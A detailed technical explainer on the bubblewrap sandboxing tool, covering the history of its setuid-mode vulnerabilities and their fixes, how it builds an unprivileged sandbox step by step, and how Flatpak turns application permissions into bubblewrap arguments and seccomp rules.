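The first report came five months after Walters announced bubblewrap. In *bubblewrap LPE*, Krahmer (2016) described a "beautiful, easy to exploit, logical bug" involving dumpable, a process flag that determines whether the kernel may save a process's memory after a crash and whether the user's other processes may control the process with `ptrace`. The kernel clears the flag when a setuid program starts. Bubblewrap set it again because root would otherwise own the process's files in `/proc`, where bubblewrap needed to write its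 ID map.

The user still couldn't attach to a process that held capabilities. But once the unprivileged setup process had dropped its capabilities, the user could take it over and send any request through its socket to the privileged process.

Mount requests were of little use to an attacker, since they affected only the sandbox. But if the sandbox had no UTS namespace of its own, a request to set the hostname renamed the whole machine. Krahmer explained that an attacker could combine this with a weakness in another program to run code as root.

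Larsson fixed both parts of the problem in version 0.1.3, which Debian packaged four days after the report. He set the dumpable flag only in the process that needed it and stopped bubblewrap from changing the hostname without a separate UTS namespace. According to Ubuntu's package history, version 0.1.4 added further protection against `ptrace`. It also dropped support for installing `bwrap` with file capabilities, an alternative to the setuid bit that had the same flaw.

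The notes to bubblewrap's *Release 0.1.3 (fixes CVE-2016-8659)* list CentOS and RHEL 7, Debian stable and Arch among the affected systems. Fedora 24 was safe because it let ordinary users create user namespaces. The developers still considered setuid bubblewrap a sensible option for distributions that didn't want to allow this. They expected to add finer controls later, such as allowing sandboxes for logged-in users but not for background services.

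### CVE-2020-5291

Version 0.4.0, from late 2019, had a flaw in `--userns2`, an option that makes bubblewrap join an existing user namespace. A user could leave the setuid process running as root and still trace it, according to NVD's *CVE-2020-5291* (2020). Tracing the process would let the user control it and so do anything root can.

Bubblewrap had relied on `geteuid()` to decide whether it still had to switch back from root. This function returns the effective user ID as it appears in the current user namespace. If that namespace doesn't map the real root user, the result is 65534 instead of 0, so bubblewrap presumably skipped the switch. The developers stopped relying on the function in version 0.4.1, released in March 2020.

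The attack needed a setuid `bwrap` and a kernel that let ordinary users create user namespaces. This combination was odd because `bwrap` doesn't need to be setuid on such a kernel. Neither Debian nor Ubuntu shipped it, but a Debian machine with version 0.4.0 became vulnerable if its administrator let ordinary users create user namespaces and left `bwrap` setuid.

Simon McVittie, who maintains the Debian package, recommended removing the setuid bit on such machines, but warned that if the administrator later disabled user namespaces, Flatpak would stop working until someone restored the bit. Whether the bit should be set depended on a kernel setting, and nothing updated it automatically when that setting changed.

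### CVE-2026-41163

In April 2026, François Diakhaté reported a flaw that closely resembled the one from 2016. It affected version 0.11.0, which was then about eighteen months old, and version 0.11.1.

By then, bubblewrap used one function to give up its privileges and set the dumpable flag. The unprivileged setup process called this function while it still had a socket to the privileged process, so a user could again attach to the setup process and send requests to the privileged one. A comment in the code justified setting the flag on the grounds that the process no longer had any privileges, but this was true only of its own capabilities.

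The request most useful to an attacker this time was for an overlay mount, which the privileged process carried out without checking whether bubblewrap was running in setuid mode. McVittie wrote in *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163* (2026) that versions before 0.11.0 were not believed to be vulnerable, probably because they had no overlay operation.

The fix consisted of two patches, which McVittie (2026) also applied to Debian 13. In one, Larsson left the dumpable flag off in the unprivileged setup process. He kept it on in the parent outside the sandbox and in the main child once they had given up their privileges, because they need the flag for some features, such as determining an application's access to portals, the services through which a sandboxed application can request things outside the sandbox. In the other patch, Diakhaté made the privileged process reject every request for an overlay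 mount in setuid mode.

Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41163* (2026) gives two severity scores, 7.0 and 8.7 out of 10. The higher score assumes a network attack by someone without an account, which doesn't match the flaw, so 7.0 is the better guide. Few machines were exposed. When Rathi (2026) opened a tracking ticket at Red Hat on 1 June, Debarshi Ray closed it the same day, noting that only setuid copies of `bwrap` were affected.

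### Whether the three flaws have a common cause

In all three cases, an ordinary user could trace a process that still had privileged work to do. In the 2016 and 2026 flaws, the traced process had no privileges of its own, but a privileged process carried out its requests.

It fits the 2020 flaw less well. The original mistake there was that bubblewrap hadn't given up root's ID, so the process was still root. If bubblewrap had given it up, the user would have gained nothing by tracing the process.

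The 2016 and 2026 flaws also depended on a second mistake, in which a privileged process accepted a request it should have refused. If the developers had given overlay mounts the same second check as the hostname, a user could still have traced the setup process in 2026 but could not have obtained an overlay mount.

Part of the trouble came from Linux, whose dumpable flag controls both a process's access to its own files in `/proc` and its protection from tracing. Bubblewrap needed both, but no value of the flag provides both. Krahmer had already objected in 2016 that setuid programs shouldn't have to change this flag to do their work.

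### How distributions moved away from setuid

Ubuntu removed the setuid bit from `bwrap` in an October 2018 security update for version 18.04, because `bwrap` didn't need it on Ubuntu's kernels. Red Hat installed `bwrap` without the bit starting with RHEL 8.

Dropping setuid was harder for Arch Linux because it offers more than one kernel. Its standard kernel had begun to allow user namespaces, so Arch rebuilt bubblewrap without setuid support. Flatpak then stopped working for people who used linux-hardened, Arch's optional kernel with extra protections. In the bug report *Incompatible with linux-hardened + flatpak*, one of them asked Arch to restore the old build, since Arch had already decided not to allow user namespaces in that kernel. Arch later offered two packages, `bubblewrap` for the standard kernel and `bubblewrap-suid` for the hardened one.

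Gentoo, whose users mostly compile their own packages, made setuid a build option called `suid`. In its August 2026 advisory for Bubblewrap, Gentoo told users to upgrade to 0.11.2 and listed no workaround for CVE-2026-41163. Because the flaw required the setuid bit, building without `suid` would have been a workaround on any kernel that allows user namespaces.

Debian spent most of 2020 considering whether to enable user namespaces by default. In April, Ben Hutchings, one of its kernel maintainers, accepted that they were probably good for the security of desktop systems, but he was less sure about servers that don't run containers (Hutchings, 2020, *Please reconsider enabling the user namespaces by default*). He also didn't want Debian to maintain its own kernel patch for the setting forever. McVittie later reported second-hand that the kernel's developers had already rejected similar patches.

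Salvatore Bonaccorso had a "gut feeling" that the restriction had spared Debian a couple of urgent security updates. Beaupré (2020) asked him for examples that people could evaluate. His main worry was the web browser, which he called a "huge gaping hole" and wanted to sandbox as tightly as possible. He also pointed out that many programs got around the restriction by running as root, so Debian might be getting "the worst of both worlds".

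### What kept the mode alive in Debian

By December 2020, the kernel team planned to allow user namespaces by default in Debian 11. McVittie therefore opened a bug against Debian's bubblewrap package to ask how it should drop setuid. He wanted to prevent attacks like CVE-2020-5291 and to restore the features that setuid mode did not allow, which the Chromium Flatpak needed.

The main obstacle was people who upgraded Debian but kept an older kernel, perhaps because a new driver didn't work. On that kernel, a `bwrap` without setuid would fail, and so would Flatpak. Many Flatpak users couldn't be expected to know which mode their kernel was in. McVittie, who was effectively the only maintainer of both packages in Debian, didn't have time to explain it to each of them.

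He considered four solutions:

- The package could include a configuration file that switched user namespaces on, even under an old kernel. This was his preference.
- Debian could copy Arch's two packages, but choosing the right one regularly confused people even on Arch, which expects its users to read the documentation.
- A program could set or clear the setuid bit each time the machine started. Hutchings had said this was the only proper way to match the bit to the running kernel, but McVittie thought it would be horrible to modify `/usr` during startup.
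- A small setuid wrapper could check whether `bwrap` needed root and drop its privileges if not. Debian would then still have a setuid program to look after.

Moritz Mühlenhoff suggested a simpler approach, in which bubblewrap would require user namespaces and stop with an error if they were unavailable. He agreed that some people had good reason to switch them off, but thought it was reasonable for those people to lose bubblewrap as a result.

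On 3 January 2021, McVittie uploaded a package that dropped the setuid bit and included the configuration file. An administrator could still restore the bit by hand. That spring, McVittie (2021) refused to make bubblewrap adapt automatically to either kind of kernel, because he thought doing so would most likely create a security flaw. Debian kept the configuration file until March 2026, long after its own kernels had made the setting their default.

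### Deprecation in April, removal in August

CVE-2026-41163 led bubblewrap's developers to deprecate setuid mode in version 0.11.2, the April 2026 release that fixed the flaw. According to bubblewrap's *Release 0.11.2*, a new build option, `support_setuid`, is off by default, and a `bwrap` built without it refuses to run if someone makes it setuid. Distributions that leave the option off can safely ignore any future flaw that affects only setuid mode.

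Debian turned the option on at first to give administrators time. On 12 May, McVittie (2026) turned it off and asked anyone who had made `bwrap` setuid to undo the change.

Version 0.12.0 removed both the option and the mode in late August. The maintainers explained in bubblewrap's *Release 0.12.0* that other changes in the version made setuid difficult to support, and that basically all modern distributions allowed unprivileged user namespaces "to some extent". In April, McVittie had already described the removal as a hardening measure. He added in *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox* (McVittie, 2026) that the risks made a setuid version "not worth keeping".

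The same release fixed a separate flaw involving symbolic links, and the fix was too complex to adapt quickly to the older versions that supported setuid. Debian therefore issued 0.12.0 to Debian 13 users as a security update, according to McVittie's changelog. Users who had made `bwrap` setuid lost the mode partway through Debian 13's life. They now see the message "setuid use of bubblewrap is not supported", which Debian documents.

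### Why bubblewrap is not a boundary between the user and the system

Bubblewrap's maintainers write in their current security policy that the tool "is not a security boundary between the user and the OS". This statement concerns only what the person who runs `bwrap` can do to the machine.

If user 1000 finds a bug that makes `bwrap` mount a directory it should have rejected, the user gains nothing, because they could have written a program that creates the same namespaces and makes the same mount. The kernel decides what user 1000 may do, and it applies the same rules to both programs.

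A setuid `bwrap` was a security boundary because it had powers that its user lacked. The goal in the policy for version 0.11.1 was that a setuid `bwrap` should not let a malicious local user do anything that would have been impossible on a kernel with unprivileged user namespaces. The 2016 flaw clearly violated this goal because it let a user rename the host.

The goal did not include keeping users of setuid bubblewrap away from risky kernel code, even if an administrator had blocked user namespaces for that purpose. The smaller exposure that Larsson described was a result of bubblewrap's design, not a requirement of the policy.

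The boundary between the confined program and the user's files matters under both versions of the policy. A launcher may depend on bubblewrap to enforce that boundary, and a bug in the setup phase can break it. One such bug, the symbolic-link flaw, let a malicious application cause files to be created outside its sandbox, normally with only the user's own rights.

### Where the risk is now

A bug in bubblewrap can no longer give an ordinary user root access. But as McVittie explained in *Linux: Disabling network namespaces* (2024), sandboxing without setuid relies on more of the kernel being secure. Every local user can reach that code, including bugs such as CVE-2016-3135 in the firewall, even if bubblewrap is removed from the machine.

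Most machines, though, already had this exposure before the 2026 removal, because their distributions had enabled unprivileged user namespaces years earlier. The removal prevents administrators from accidentally combining these namespaces with a setuid `bwrap`, as they could in 2020.

It is harder to say whether opening user namespaces was worthwhile. Bubblewrap's setuid mode had three known root flaws in ten years, each exploitable only under certain conditions. Debian's discussion produced no comparable count of kernel flaws, so it never tested Bonaccorso's gut feeling against Beaupré's concern about browsers. On a desktop, where people open web pages and untrusted files, Beaupré's argument seems stronger, because user namespaces also let browsers and image viewers sandbox themselves. On a server that runs no sandboxes or containers, user namespaces bring the risk without that benefit,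 so there is little reason to leave them enabled.

With a current bubblewrap, administrators can no longer use Flatpak while keeping user namespaces closed to unprivileged users. In October 2026, Debian 12 still had the older bubblewrap 0.8.0, which runs setuid if an administrator sets the bit. But when McVittie announced 0.12.0, no version that supported setuid had the fix for the symbolic-link flaw.

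## How bubblewrap sets up a sandbox without privilege

When an ordinary user starts `bwrap`, it has no special privileges. It creates a user namespace, uses its capabilities there to build a file tree, and gives them up before it starts the confined program.

Suppose user 1000 is in `/home/user/project` and wants a shell that can run the machine's programs and change the project, but has no network and can't see the rest of the home directory:

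```
bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr \
      --symlink usr/bin /bin \
      --symlink usr/lib /lib \
      --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
      --bind /home/user/project /home/user/project \
      --proc /proc --dev /dev \
      --unshare-pid --unshare-ipc --unshare-net \
      /bin/sh
```

The three links assume that the host keeps its programs and libraries under `/usr`, as most distributions now do. The command leaves out `--new-session` because that option breaks interactive shells, which is why the developers made it optional in January 2017 (McVittie, 2026, *changelog 0.12.0 1*). A launcher that runs untrusted commands should either add `--new-session` or block the terminal attack with a seccomp filter.

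The steps below follow the order in the source code of bubblewrap 0.11.1, which Debian publishes. Version 0.12.0 removed the setuid code paths, which this run doesn't use, and changed how bubblewrap resolves symbolic links during setup.

### From the command line to the new namespaces

`bwrap` sets `no_new_privs` before it reads any options, so nothing in the sandbox ever runs without the flag.

It then reads the arguments from left to right before mounting anything. Each file option becomes an entry in a list, and each `--unshare` option sets a flag. The first word that isn't an option, here `/bin/sh`, is the program to run. The command has no option for a user namespace, but `bwrap` will create one anyway for anyone who isn't root because it couldn't create the other namespaces without it.

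Bubblewrap makes a single `clone` call to start a child process in five new namespaces: user, mount, PID, IPC and network. The parent keeps running outside the sandbox until the shell ends. The child is process 1 in the new PID namespace and does the rest of the setup. It waits for a signal from the parent. If the launcher passed `--info-fd`, the parent reports the child's process ID to the launcher before sending that signal.

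The child configures the loopback device and then writes its ID maps. With `--dev`, it has to mount the terminal filesystem devpts, which fails in a namespace where the root ID has no mapping. The child therefore writes `0 1000 1` instead of `1000 1000 1`, so user 1000 appears as root for most of the setup, although it should appear as 1000 in the sandbox.

### Building the file tree between `/oldroot` and `/newroot`

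The child makes mount sharing one-way, so that new mounts can still pass from the host to the sandbox but not back.

Next, it mounts an empty tmpfs at `/tmp`. The developers chose `/tmp` because it is sure to exist and an attacker can't have replaced it with a symbolic link. The host's `/tmp` doesn't change. In the tmpfs, the child creates the directories `oldroot` and `newroot`. It then calls `pivot_root`, which makes the tmpfs the root directory and moves the previous root to `oldroot`. The child now has this file tree:

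```
/           the temporary tmpfs
/oldroot    the host's whole file tree
/newroot    the sandbox's file tree, still empty
```

The child needs access to both trees to copy mounts from one to the other. For `--ro-bind /usr /usr`, it mounts `/oldroot/usr` at `/newroot/usr`. Keeping the trees side by side also lets a user bind something over `/`, because the new mount covers only `/newroot` and the host's files stay available for the next option.

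The child has already resolved any symbolic links in the source paths, because an absolute link would lead to the wrong place after the switch. If `/home/user/project` is a link to `/data/project`, the child binds `/data/project`. If a source doesn't exist, `bwrap` stops with the message `Can't find source path`, unless the user chose `--bind-try`, which skips it.

The child then works through its list of file options in the order in which the user gave them.

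Bubblewrap bind-mounts `/usr` read-only and has the kernel ignore setuid bits and device files there. These settings apply to the mounts that exist during setup. If the administrator later mounts a disk under `/usr`, the disk can appear in the sandbox with the host's settings, though the user's file permissions still apply.

The three symbolic links need no mounts. The child creates them with exactly the text in the arguments, so `/bin` points to `usr/bin`.

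The project needs a parent directory, so the child creates an empty `/home/user` in the new tree, on a writable tmpfs. The shell can save a file there as `/home/user/notes.txt` without any error, but the file disappears when the sandbox exits. To prevent this, the user can add `--remount-ro /` after the other file options. Saving the file then fails, but the project stays writable because `--remount-ro` changes only the mount at `/`, not those beneath it.

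For `--proc`, the child mounts a new `/proc` because the sandbox has its own PID namespace. Without `--unshare-pid`, it would bind the host's `/proc` instead. The child also checks four entries that could be dangerous if writable, and covers any writable ones with read-only mounts. One of the four is `/proc/sysrq-trigger`, which a process with write access can use to shut down the machine. User 1000 shouldn't be able to write to any of them, so the check is only a precaution.

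An ordinary user can't create device files, so for `--dev` the child binds a few of the host's harmless devices, but no disks, into a new tmpfs. If `bwrap`'s output goes to a terminal, the child also binds that terminal as `/dev/console` so programs in the sandbox can look up the terminal's name.

After finishing the list, the child detaches `/oldroot`. It calls `pivot_root` a second time to make `/newroot` the root directory, then detaches the temporary tmpfs. The rest of the host's files no longer have a path in the sandbox, and `ls /oldroot` fails.

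### Argument order

The order of the options matters when one mount lies inside another. Suppose the project has a `config` directory that the shell should be able to read but not change. These arguments work:

```
--bind    /home/user/project        /home/user/project
--ro-bind /home/user/project/config /home/user/project/config
```

These don't:

```
--ro-bind /home/user/project/config /home/user/project/config
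--bind    /home/user/project        /home/user/project
```

In the second version, the child mounts the writable project over the read-only `config`, and `bwrap` prints no warning. The shell can then change the project's ordinary `config` directory.

The opposite mistake is easier to notice. If a user puts `--ro-bind / /` after the project's `--bind`, the read-only host tree covers the writable project, and the first attempt to save a file fails.

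Bubblewrap also creates any missing destination, which can leave traces on the host. With `--bind /home/user/project /home/user/project --tmpfs /home/user/project/cache`, the child mounts a tmpfs on the project's `cache` directory. If that directory doesn't exist, the child creates it in the real project, and the empty directory remains after the sandbox ends. The child can't create a missing directory inside a read-only mount, so `bwrap` stops with an error.

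### The nested user namespace

The file tree is now ready, but the user still appears as root. The kernel doesn't let the child rewrite its ID map, so the child creates a second user namespace inside the first and writes this map there:

```
1000 0 1
```

ID 1000 in the second namespace maps to ID 0 in the first, which maps to user 1000 on the host. In the finished sandbox, `id -u` prints 1000 and `cat /proc/self/uid_map` prints the line above. If the user leaves out `--dev`, the child needs only one user namespace, and the file contains `1000 1000 1`.

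The child then drops all its capabilities. The user can check this by running `grep -E 'CapEff|NoNewPrivs' /proc/self/status` in the shell. The output shows only zeros for the effective capabilities and a 1 for `no_new_privs`.

### How `--disable-userns` works

The shell has no capabilities, but it could still create its own user namespace, where it would have capabilities that let it rearrange its file tree or reach the firewall code affected by CVE-2016-3135.

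Bubblewrap 0.8.0 added `--disable-userns` to stop this. The option relies on a kernel limit, `user.max_user_namespaces`, which each user namespace has for the namespaces created below it. The steps are:

1. The child sets the limit in the first user namespace to 1.
2. It creates the second user namespace, which uses up the limit.
3. It tries to create a third. If this succeeds, `bwrap` stops with an error, since the option hasn't worked.

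Raising the limit inside the second namespace wouldn't help the shell, because the limit in the first still applies and the shell can't change it.

A launcher can also forbid new namespaces with a seccomp filter, but this is harder to get right. The filter has to cover every system call that can create a namespace, and the newer `clone3` call passes its flags in memory, where a filter can't read them. Griffis (2023), in *[GLib] Use bubblewraps new --disable-userns option when available*, proposed using `--disable-userns` in the browser engine WebKit because it doesn't depend on such filters and "should be more robust".

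McVittie added version 0.8.0 to Debian's main development branch in February 2023 partly because of this option. If someone found another Flatpak flaw like CVE-2021-41133 while Debian 12 was in use, the option would give Debian more ways to fix it.

In version 0.11.1, the user also has to write `--unshare-user`, even though `bwrap` would create the user namespace anyway. The program checks for the explicit option before it adds its own default. `--unshare-all` isn't enough, because it creates a user namespace only if possible.

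### Starting the shell

The child restores the user's working directory, `/home/user/project`, because it also exists in the sandbox. If the user had started in `/home/user/Downloads`, which is missing from the sandbox, the shell would start in the home directory, `/home/user`. That directory exists because the child created it as the project's parent. If it were missing too, the shell would start in `/`.

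It then forks. The original child remains as process 1, and the new process, number 2, becomes the shell.

If the launcher supplied a seccomp filter, process 2 installs it just before starting the program. Until the developers moved this step to the end in January 2017, the filter also had to allow the system calls that `bwrap` used for the remaining setup. It still has to allow the call that starts the program. Process 1 installs the same filter, presumably to keep the confined program from using `ptrace` to take over an unfiltered process. The filter must therefore also allow the few calls that process 1 makes while it waits.

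A launcher can supply several filters with `--add-seccomp-fd`. Every filter except possibly the last must allow the call that installs the next one, according to the manual page that Arch Linux publishes.

If `bwrap` can't start the program, it prints an `execvp` error. For example, without the `/lib64` link on an ordinary 64-bit PC, the user may see `execvp /bin/sh: No such file or directory` even though `/bin/sh` exists. The missing file is the loader that the kernel needs to start the shell.

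### Process 1 and the exit status

When a process ends, the kernel keeps a small record of it until its parent collects the exit status. If the parent has already ended, process 1 in the PID namespace has to collect it instead. Most programs aren't written to clean up after processes they didn't start, so these records would pile up if one ran as process 1. Bubblewrap supplies its own process 1, which does little besides collect exit statuses. If the sandboxed program can do this itself, the launcher can use `--as-pid-1` to run it as process 1.

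Process 1 also passes the shell's exit status to the parent outside the sandbox through a shared counter, and the parent exits with the same status. The counter can't signal a zero, so process 1 adds one to the status and the parent subtracts it.

If the user types `exit 7` in the sandbox's shell, `echo $?` on the host prints 7. If a signal ends that shell, the status is 128 plus the signal's number, so `echo $?` prints 137 after `kill -9 $$` in the sandbox. Shells such as bash use the same convention, but it is ambiguous because a program can also exit normally with status 137.

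Setup errors are similarly ambiguous, because `bwrap` exits with status 1 when it can't build the sandbox, and `grep` returns the same status when it finds no match. A launcher can tell the two cases apart with `--json-status-fd`, which makes `bwrap` write a separate record of the exit status only if the program started.

The parent doesn't wait for background processes. If the program is `sh -c 'sleep 600 & exit 3'`, `bwrap` returns 3 immediately, but `sleep` and process 1 keep running for ten minutes, so a launcher can't assume that the sandbox has ended when `bwrap` returns. With the option `--die-with-parent`, the kernel kills process 1 when the parent exits, and with it everything else in the PID namespace. The option also ends the sandbox if the launcher crashes.

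The parent process depends on a signal called SIGCHLD, which the kernel sends when a child process ends. Some launchers, such as programs written in Erlang, ignore this signal, and `bwrap` used to inherit that setting. According to its release notes, bubblewrap 0.11.1 restores normal handling.

### What the shell can and can't see

In the sandbox, `ls /` prints `bin`, `dev`, `home`, `lib`, `lib64`, `proc` and `usr`. `ls -A /home/user` prints only `project`, so programs can't read the SSH keys in `/home/user/.ssh`. There is no `/etc`, so programs can't look up the user's name, and there is no `/tmp` unless the user adds `--tmpfs /tmp`.

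`touch /usr/test` fails in the sandbox, but that alone proves little, because user 1000 normally can't write to `/usr` on the host either. The error message is `Permission denied` on the host and `Read-only file system` in the sandbox. A read-only mount matters more for files the user owns, such as the project's `config` directory.

Inside the sandbox, `echo $$` prints 2, the shell's process ID. `ls /proc` shows numbered directories for process 1, the shell, and `ls`, but not for the user's browser or editor.

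The `--unshare-ipc` option gives the sandbox its own IPC namespace, which hides the host's System V shared memory segments. After `ipcmk -M 4096` creates a segment on the host, `ipcs -m` lists it there but shows an empty list in the sandbox. Many newer programs instead share memory through files in `/dev/shm`, which the IPC namespace doesn't isolate. The `--dev` option hides those files by creating a new, empty `/dev/shm` in the sandbox. A launcher that binds the host's `/dev/shm` into the sandbox exposes them even with `--unshare-ipc`.

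Inside the sandbox, `cat /proc/net/dev` lists a single network device, `lo`. If a web server is listening on port 8000 of the host's loopback address, `curl http://127.0.0.1:8000` works on the host. In the sandbox the connection is refused, because the sandbox has its own loopback device and nothing is listening on it.

The sandbox has no other network device because a physical one, such as a Wi-Fi card, can belong to only one network namespace at a time, and moving it out of the host's namespace requires `CAP_NET_ADMIN` in that namespace. Connecting the two namespaces with a pair of virtual devices requires the same capability, which user 1000 has only inside the sandbox. Bubblewrap therefore lets users choose only between the host's whole network and none. A launcher that needs partial access has to arrange it separately, for example by binding a proxy's socket into the sandbox.

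A user can check that the network namespace is separate by running `readlink /proc/self/ns/net` inside and outside the sandbox and comparing the numbers. The same check works for `mnt`, `pid` and `ipc`.

### When the kernel refuses a namespace

If `clone` fails, `bwrap` prints a message that depends on the kernel's error code:

| Start of the message | Error code | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| `No permissions to create a new namespace` | EPERM | The system doesn't let ordinary users create user namespaces |
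| `Creating new namespace failed, likely because the kernel does not support user namespaces` | EINVAL | Whoever built the kernel left the feature out |
| `Creating new namespace failed: nesting depth or /proc/sys/user/max_*_namespaces exceeded` | ENOSPC | The user has reached a limit, or the administrator has set it to 0 |

On Debian, the first message can mean that `kernel.unprivileged_userns_clone` is 0, and Debian's version of the message links to Debian's own instructions. The message is only a guess based on the error code. A seccomp filter around `bwrap`, such as one from a container manager, can cause the same error.

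The third message is easy to misread because it mentions nesting depth. Debian's recommended way to disable user namespaces is to set `user.max_user_namespaces` to 0, so on a hardened machine the message may mean that the administrator has done this. `cat /proc/sys/user/max_user_namespaces` shows the limit. The message also appears when someone runs `bwrap` inside a sandbox that uses `--disable-userns`.

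In version 0.11.1, the second message also includes advice to install `bwrap` setuid, but version 0.12.0 will not run that way.

Sometimes the kernel creates the namespaces, but a security module restricts what the process can do in them. The run then fails at a later step, for example with the error `setting up uid map` and the kernel's reason. A similar restriction made bubblewrap's own automated tests fail after they moved to a newer Ubuntu, until a contributor enabled user namespaces there.

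`bwrap` doesn't start the shell without a sandbox after any of these errors. Even `--unshare-user-try`, which is meant to continue without a user namespace, makes no difference for an ordinary user, because `bwrap` can't build that user's sandbox without the namespace. A launcher may still respond to the error by running the command unconfined itself.

### What `--not-a-security-boundary` changes

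Some launchers use bubblewrap only to rearrange files. Steam, for example, does this to give some games a predictable set of libraries. For these launchers, a setup error that leaves one directory with the wrong settings is harmless, but such an error used to stop the game from starting.

Antonio Ospite proposed a flag for these launchers in bubblewrap's pull request 751, which McVittie merged in June 2026. The flag, `--not-a-security-boundary`, lets `bwrap` continue after certain errors. The release notes for bubblewrap 0.12.0, the first version with the flag, give the example of a failure to change the settings of a mount beneath another.

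Linux keeps separate settings for each mount, so if other filesystems are mounted under `/mnt`, `--ro-bind /mnt /mnt` has to make each of them read-only individually. This can fail for an automount, where systemd mounts a disk only when a program first opens the directory.

Ospite tested the flag with two automounts, `/mnt/good`, which had a working disk image, and `/mnt/bad`, whose disk didn't exist. While other programs were trying to open both, Ospite bound `/mnt` read-only. `bwrap` printed this warning and started the command:

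```
bwrap: Can't remount /newroot/mnt/bad submount (No such device), ignoring error
```

In the sandbox, `/proc/self/mountinfo` listed `/mnt` and the disk image at `/mnt/good` as read-only, but `/mnt/bad` as writable. No disk was mounted at `/mnt/bad`, so the test exposed no files. McVittie had predicted this result during the review and given it as the reason `bwrap` must stop by default.

The error depends on timing. If no program is trying to open the missing disk when `bwrap` starts, systemd accepts the new settings and the setup succeeds even without the flag. An application may therefore start on one attempt and fail on the next. A launcher that confines untrusted programs should leave the flag out despite these failures, because with the flag, a directory that the launcher set as read-only can be writable, with only a one-line warning.

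## How Flatpak uses bubblewrap, and what it assumes

A desktop application needs many more bubblewrap arguments than a shell does, because it has to draw windows, play sounds and save settings. Flatpak generates these arguments from a permissions file that comes with each application.

### The file tree

Suppose user 1000 has installed a text editor with the ID `org.example.Editor` and types `flatpak run org.example.Editor`. If the editor has no extra permissions, the launch code that Larsson and Figuière wrote in *flatpak-run.c* for Flatpak 1.16.3 passes these arguments to bubblewrap, along with many others:

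```
bwrap --ro-bind RUNTIME /usr \
      --ro-bind APP /app \
      --unshare-user --disable-userns \
      --proc /proc --unshare-pid \
      --bind PRIVATE/data /var/data \
      --symlink usr/bin /bin \
      --seccomp FILTER \
      --unshare-ipc --unshare-net \
      --dev /dev \
      --bind PRIVATE PRIVATE \
      -- editor
```

`RUNTIME` and `APP` stand for the directories where Flatpak installed the runtime and the editor, `PRIVATE` for `/home/user/.var/app/org.example.Editor`, and `FILTER` for the number of an open file that holds the seccomp filter.

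Bubblewrap starts from its usual empty root. Flatpak mounts the runtime at `/usr`, so none of the host's programs are there, and mounts the editor's files at `/app`. Both mounts are read-only, so the editor can't modify its own program. Flatpak also takes most of `/etc` from the runtime, but writes a new `/etc/passwd` that lists only the user and an account for unmapped IDs.

The editor can save files permanently only in its private directory. Desktop programs use variables such as `XDG_DATA_HOME` to find where to keep their data, and Flatpak points these variables to that directory. A program that ignores them and writes to `~/.foo` loses those files when it exits, because the rest of the home directory is a tmpfs. According to Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions*, a packager can prevent this with `--persist=.foo`, which binds a folder from the private directory at that path.

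Flatpak requests user, PID, IPC and network namespaces, and bubblewrap always adds a mount namespace. Flatpak doesn't request a UTS namespace, so the editor can read the machine's real hostname. Larsson's statement on GNOME's blog that Flatpak enables "all the available namespaces" is therefore slightly too strong.

On the first launch, Flatpak runs bubblewrap twice. It first runs `ldconfig` in a smaller sandbox to index the libraries in the runtime and the application, then starts the editor in the second sandbox. Flatpak saves the index under `.ld.so` in the private directory and makes a new one when the application or the runtime changes.

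Users can inspect the result with `flatpak run --command=sh org.example.Editor`, which opens a shell in the editor's sandbox. GNOME's *Flatpak in detail, part 3* suggests running `mount` there to list everything Flatpak has put into the tree.

### What the seccomp filter blocks

Flatpak's filter allows every system call that isn't on a list. These are the main entries:

| Blocked | Reason |
|---|---|
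| `mount`, `chroot`, `pivot_root`, `unshare`, `setns`, and `clone` if it would create a user namespace | The application could rearrange its file tree |
| `clone3` | The filter can't read its flags, which are in memory |
| Newer mount calls, such as `open_tree` and `move_mount` | They can also change the file tree |
| The terminal requests `TIOCSTI` and `TIOCLINUX` | They can insert text into a terminal outside the sandbox |
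| `ptrace` and `perf_event_open` | Developers can debug and profile from outside, and `perf` has had many security flaws |
| `add_key`, `keyctl` and `request_key` | The kernel's key store may hold other programs' secrets |
| `syslog` | It reads the kernel's log |
| Sockets other than local, IPv4, IPv6 and netlink | They reach rarely used network code, such as DECnet |

Most blocked calls fail with a permission error, but `clone3` fails as if the kernel didn't support it. Programs then fall back to the older `clone`, whose flags the filter can check.

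A list of forbidden system calls goes out of date when the kernel adds new calls. This caused CVE-2021-41133, because Flatpak's filter didn't yet cover `clone3` or the newer mount calls. Flatpak's developers then blocked all the newer mount calls without trying to work out which were dangerous.

Flatpak restricts mounts because of a file called `/.flatpak-info`. It places this file in each sandbox, and services on the host read it to identify the application contacting them and check its permissions. An application that could mount its own version over the file could escape the sandbox by giving those services false information. Flatpak therefore blocks nested user namespaces with both the filter and `--disable-userns`. A setuid `bwrap` didn't support that option, so on those systems Flatpak relied on the filter alone.

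The `TIOCSTI` entry blocks the terminal attack in CVE-2017-5226, as does `--new-session`. bubblewrap's maintainers consider the flaw a vulnerability in Flatpak, not in bubblewrap, because the launcher is responsible for security policy.

### How permissions become arguments

A real editor would be of little use with the arguments above, since it couldn't even open a window. Its packager therefore requests permissions, which Flatpak stores in a file called `metadata` next to the installed application:

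```
[Context]
shared=network;
sockets=wayland;
filesystems=home;
```

Flatpak loads this file at launch, then applies any overrides saved by the user or administrator, and finally any command-line options. The runtime also has a metadata file, but Flatpak takes only settings such as environment variables from it, so a runtime can't give an application more access.

| Entry in `metadata` | Effect on bubblewrap's arguments |
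|---|---|
| `shared=network` | Flatpak leaves out `--unshare-net` |
| `shared=ipc` | Flatpak leaves out `--unshare-ipc` |
| `sockets=wayland` | Flatpak binds in the socket of the Wayland display server |
| `devices=dri` | Flatpak binds in graphics devices, such as `/dev/dri` |
| `devices=all` | Flatpak binds in the host's `/dev`, but not its shared memory |
| `filesystems=xdg-download:ro` | Flatpak binds in the Downloads directory, read-only |
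| `filesystems=home` | Flatpak binds in the home directory, writable |

With `filesystems=home`, the editor can read the user's SSH keys. Two directories stay hidden unless the packager names them separately: `~/.var/app`, which holds other applications' data, and `~/.local/share/flatpak`, where Flatpak keeps the applications this user has installed. The broader `host` permission adds most of the machine's other directories, but `/usr` still comes from the runtime, and the host's `/usr` appears under `/run/host`.

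A user can withdraw home access with `flatpak override --user --nofilesystem=home org.example.Editor`. According to Flatpak's manual, this doesn't affect narrower permissions. If the packager also requested `xdg-config/MyApp`, the editor keeps access to that directory. The option `--nofilesystem=host:reset` removes all the file permissions the application came with.

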